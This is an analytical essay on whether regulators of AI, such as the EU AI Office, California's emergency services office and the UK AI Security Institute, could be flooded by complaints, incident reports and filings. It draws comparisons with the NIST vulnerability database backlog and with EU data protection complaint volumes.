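In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the main overseer of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

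Companies must notify the Commission when a model passes a threshold of computing power, supply documents on request, and report serious incidents. Those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. Under the code, they must report an incident within two to fifteen days, depending on its severity. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes three channels the office has also opened for other people. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with AI companies can report wrongdoing confidentially.

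National authorities will handle most other uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission about their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products until August 2028.

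US states have gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

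Britain has no general AI law. The government's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, tests models that companies share voluntarily. It has no power to demand access and no duty to answer complaints. Existing regulators cover AI within their own fields, so a person whose data ended up in a training set would complain to the Information Commissioner's Office.

| Body | What reaches it | Must it deal with every item? |
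|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Incident reports, safety documents, complaints, tips from insiders | It must take public complaints into account, but need not decide each one |
| National AI authorities in the EU | Complaints and incident reports about particular uses of AI | The same |
| Data protection authorities in the EU | Complaints about personal data, including its use in AI | Yes, and they must tell the person how the case is going |
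| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports from developers and the public | Only the developers' reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | No |

Consultations on AI policy also draw many responses. The British government received more than 11,500 responses to its 2024–25 consultation on AI and copyright, and the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI plan in 2025. At ten minutes each, reading the British responses would take one person about a year of full-time work. That is a lot for a small policy team, although officials can group similar answers and need not reply to each.

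### The vulnerability database that fell behind

No AI regulator has yet reported a flood. The closest documented case is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a technical oversight body that has fallen behind. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database and also houses the federal centre that tests AI models.

Someone who finds a security flaw in software can have it listed under a standard number, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Analysts at NIST then work out how severe the flaw is and which products contain it, and security teams use this information to decide what to fix first. The number of flaws waiting for analysis rose from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*.

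AI did not start this backlog. The analysts are contractors, and their contract lapsed in February 2024. NIST had known for two years that it would need a replacement, but the programme was short of staff until late November, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had also stopped contributing money. Fifty cybersecurity organisations wrote to NIST about the backlog in 2024 and got no answer, according to *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) concluded that NIST had not managed the database well enough to clear the backlog or keep up with new submissions.

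In 2025 the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). But 48,150 new flaws appeared that year, according to *100.000 CVEs*, a German news report (Cornelißen, 2026). The gap of about 6,000 accounts for less than half of the growth in the backlog since February 2024. Most of the growth therefore probably dates from the months without enough analysts, as one would expect if the office had no spare capacity to catch up.

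Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's security researchers reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*. By 13 November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told The Register, a technology news site, that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the firm is seeing. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, adds other causes, such as organisations clearing their backlogs of unreported flaws and closer scrutiny of open-source software. AI had become much better at finding flaws by then, and these other causes are unlikely to have doubled the monthly total within eight months.

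At its record pace of about 3,500 a month, NIST could have enriched only a third of August's arrivals. If it had kept trying to analyse everything at that pace, its backlog would have grown by more than 60,000 by mid-November.

NIST had already stopped trying to analyse every flaw. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. It lists the others as "lowest priority" and may analyse one if a user asks by email. It moved the unanalysed flaws from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely scores a flaw's severity when the organisation that submitted it has already done so. In effect, NIST dropped a duty it had set itself, which a court or an FOI office could not have done.

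The loss may be modest. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has stayed steady, so most of the flaws NIST now skips will never be exploited. But if the number of flaws doubles, so does the number exploited, and nobody knows in advance which ones those will be. Attackers took 24 hours on average to exploit a flaw in 2026, down from 72 the year before, according to an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future quoted by Carrier Management. An analysis that arrives only after a user has emailed to ask for it may therefore come too late.

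The quality of reports has also suffered. The software security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one online repository, but they still reached the official database, and one had the highest possible severity score (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the database with more automation and AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September CISA followed with a plan to improve data quality (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

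The 2026 surge counts as flooding and is a good guide to what could happen to a public database of AI incidents, which would also take reports from thousands of people and need experts to interpret them. It is a poorer guide to what could happen to regulators like the AI Office, which deal mainly with a few large companies.

### Data protection complaints

Europe's data protection authorities are an example of technology regulators that have to deal with every complaint. Under the GDPR, anyone can complain free of charge. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate, and the person can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. The authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the European Commission's 2024 review of the law.

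These authorities already oversee AI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to suspend the practice. The same office received 11,091 new cases from individuals that year and closed 10,510. Although it nearly kept up, staff can't examine how a company trains its models while they are handling a dispute over a neighbour's security camera.

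The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff at data protection authorities across the EU for a 2024 report. Many said that complaints, including trivial ones, left them too little time to investigate on their own initiative. Such investigations matter especially for AI, because people cannot complain about a practice they don't know exists. Someone refused a loan may suspect an algorithm, but the public cannot see whether a developer skipped a safety test.

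Refusing the extra complaints is difficult. Austria's data protection authority turned away a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months, relying on a law that lets authorities refuse "excessive" requests. In January 2025 the EU's highest court held that the number of complaints alone was not enough and that an authority must show an abusive intention. Britain's regulator, the ICO, has more discretion. It receives about 40,000 data protection complaints a year, and in 2025 it consulted on rules for deciding how fully to investigate each one.

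Bulk filing can also help enforcement. In 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb wrote software that scanned websites for unlawful cookie banners and drafted complaints. It sent the first drafts to the companies, many of which changed their banners, and then filed 422 complaints with ten authorities. The authorities set up a joint task force and agreed on a common view of the rules. Sorting 422 complaints about the same problem took much less work than 422 different disputes would have. An AI safety group could use the same method against developers that fail to publish required documents.

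### Long filings and lawsuits from AI companies

A single regulated company can also overload its regulator. Suppose the AI Office asks a developer 30 questions and receives a 6,000-page answer. At two minutes a page, one person needs five working weeks to read it. Officials cannot just skip parts of it, because the Commission must hear a company's defence before it imposes a fine, and a court may overturn a decision that ignored an important point. The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading or incomplete information, but it is much harder to punish one for giving too much.

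Large companies could do this long before AI. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel fought the decision in court for 15 years and won most of its case. A company that can pay dozens of lawyers gains little from cheaper drafting. AI probably matters more for smaller developers, which can now produce paperwork that used to need a large legal department. AI companies already go to court over quite modest rules. At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

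Regulators can defend themselves against this with measures they could not fairly use on the public. They can set page limits, require a standard format or charge companies for the cost of supervision. The usual objection to such hurdles, that they deter poor and vulnerable people, hardly applies to a company worth billions. The EU's General Court already limits a company's main written submission in a case like this to about 50 pages.

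### Money, court time and attention

Hammond's argument relies most on strain in parts of the state other than AI regulators. In the scenario, courts, tax offices and drug regulators fail, not a specialised AI regulator, which barely existed in 2023. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast interview, Hammond says computing power in everyone's hands "starts to overwhelm the capabilities of the state".

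Flooding is more likely to draw skilled staff away from AI oversight than to cut its funding. Britain's AI Security Institute costs less than £100 million a year, about what the state spent on asylum hotels in eleven days at their peak, so closing it would free very little money for shortening a long benefits queue. The IRS has ordered employees from other units to answer phones, and a government short of people who can build AI tools might similarly move them from testing models to clearing a backlog.

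Slow courts hinder AI regulators more in some places than others. California's attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty from a developer, so a slow court delays the penalty, though judges can hear an emergency request first. The European Commission imposes its fines itself, and an appeal does not automatically suspend them. A slow court there delays the company's challenge more than it delays the regulator, although uncertainty about the outcome may make officials cautious.

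Flooding's effect on political attention is the hardest to measure. Ministers who spend a year on a collapsed benefits system have less time for a bill on AI. But flooding can also push AI up the agenda. Fake-looking letters to Southern California's air regulator, for example, helped to prompt a new state law. There is no documented example of a government neglecting AI oversight because filings had overwhelmed another service.

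### Why AI regulators may be safe

Schmitz and colleagues consider services most exposed when a successful filing is worth a lot of money, although regulatory complaints make up 10 of their 84 cases, the second-largest group after courts. A complaint to an AI regulator wins the complainant no money, which is a reason to worry less about flooding there. But data protection complaints are usually worth no money either, and people still file more than 100,000 a year.

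There are also few developers of the most capable models. Perhaps 15 companies worldwide fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models. If each released four such models a year and sent a 200-page report on each, the AI Office would receive 12,000 pages a year. One person could read them in ten weeks. Even if AI made the reports five times as long, reading them would occupy about one of the evaluation unit's 36 employees full-time.

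These filings can follow a fixed structure because the regulator chooses what to ask for. The EU's code already lists what a safety report must contain. A developer must also deal with the regulator again for its next model, so it has more reason to write clearly than someone who files a single complaint. Regulators could also use AI to compare each report with the last one, which is much easier than judging a benefits appeal.

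Most AI regulators can also choose what to pursue. Californian officials can leave the public's reports unread, and the AI Office can set aside a weak complaint without deciding it. This discretion protects them from the kind of backlog that builds up in a court.

Expertise is probably the scarcest resource in AI oversight. To check a claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, a regulator needs people who can test the model, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. If an office's work is already waiting for testers, doubling the number of pages it receives would hardly slow it further. Regulators may also receive too little information, a problem that more reading time would not solve. After the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post,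 according to 高.

This argument almost completely answers the worry about direct overload by developers, but it is weaker for reports from the public. Discretion lets an office ignore bad reports, but somebody still has to find the good ones. Suppose ten insiders a year send the AI Office a serious warning, and chatbots lead 5,000 other people to send their own worries through the same channel. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take one employee about a year, which the office can manage. But if a tired reader wrongly discards one genuine warning in ten, the office loses one a year, and that one might concern the most dangerous model. The office also cannot easily limit how many reports each person sends, because a whistleblowing channel has to let people stay anonymous.

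### Which bodies are exposed

Europe's data protection authorities are the most exposed to flooding, since they must deal with every complaint, cannot refuse someone just for filing often, and already oversee how AI companies use personal data. Databases that accept reports from anyone are the next most exposed. As happened with the NVD, they can fall behind, but staff can still prioritize the most important work if no law requires them to do all of it.

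The national authorities that enforce the AI Act could also be flooded with complaints. When the postponed high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, people who think software unfairly rejected them for a job or a loan will be able to complain to these authorities, and to use a chatbot to write the complaint. The law gives these authorities more discretion than data protection authorities have. But many will be new and small, and some countries may give the job to an existing regulator that already has a backlog.

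The EU AI Office is exposed to flooding mainly through its public and whistleblowing channels, and much less through developers' reports. New York's new office and Britain's AI Security Institute face little risk from flooding because nearly everything they receive comes from a handful of companies. The British institute's weakness is that those companies can stop sharing their models with it at any time.
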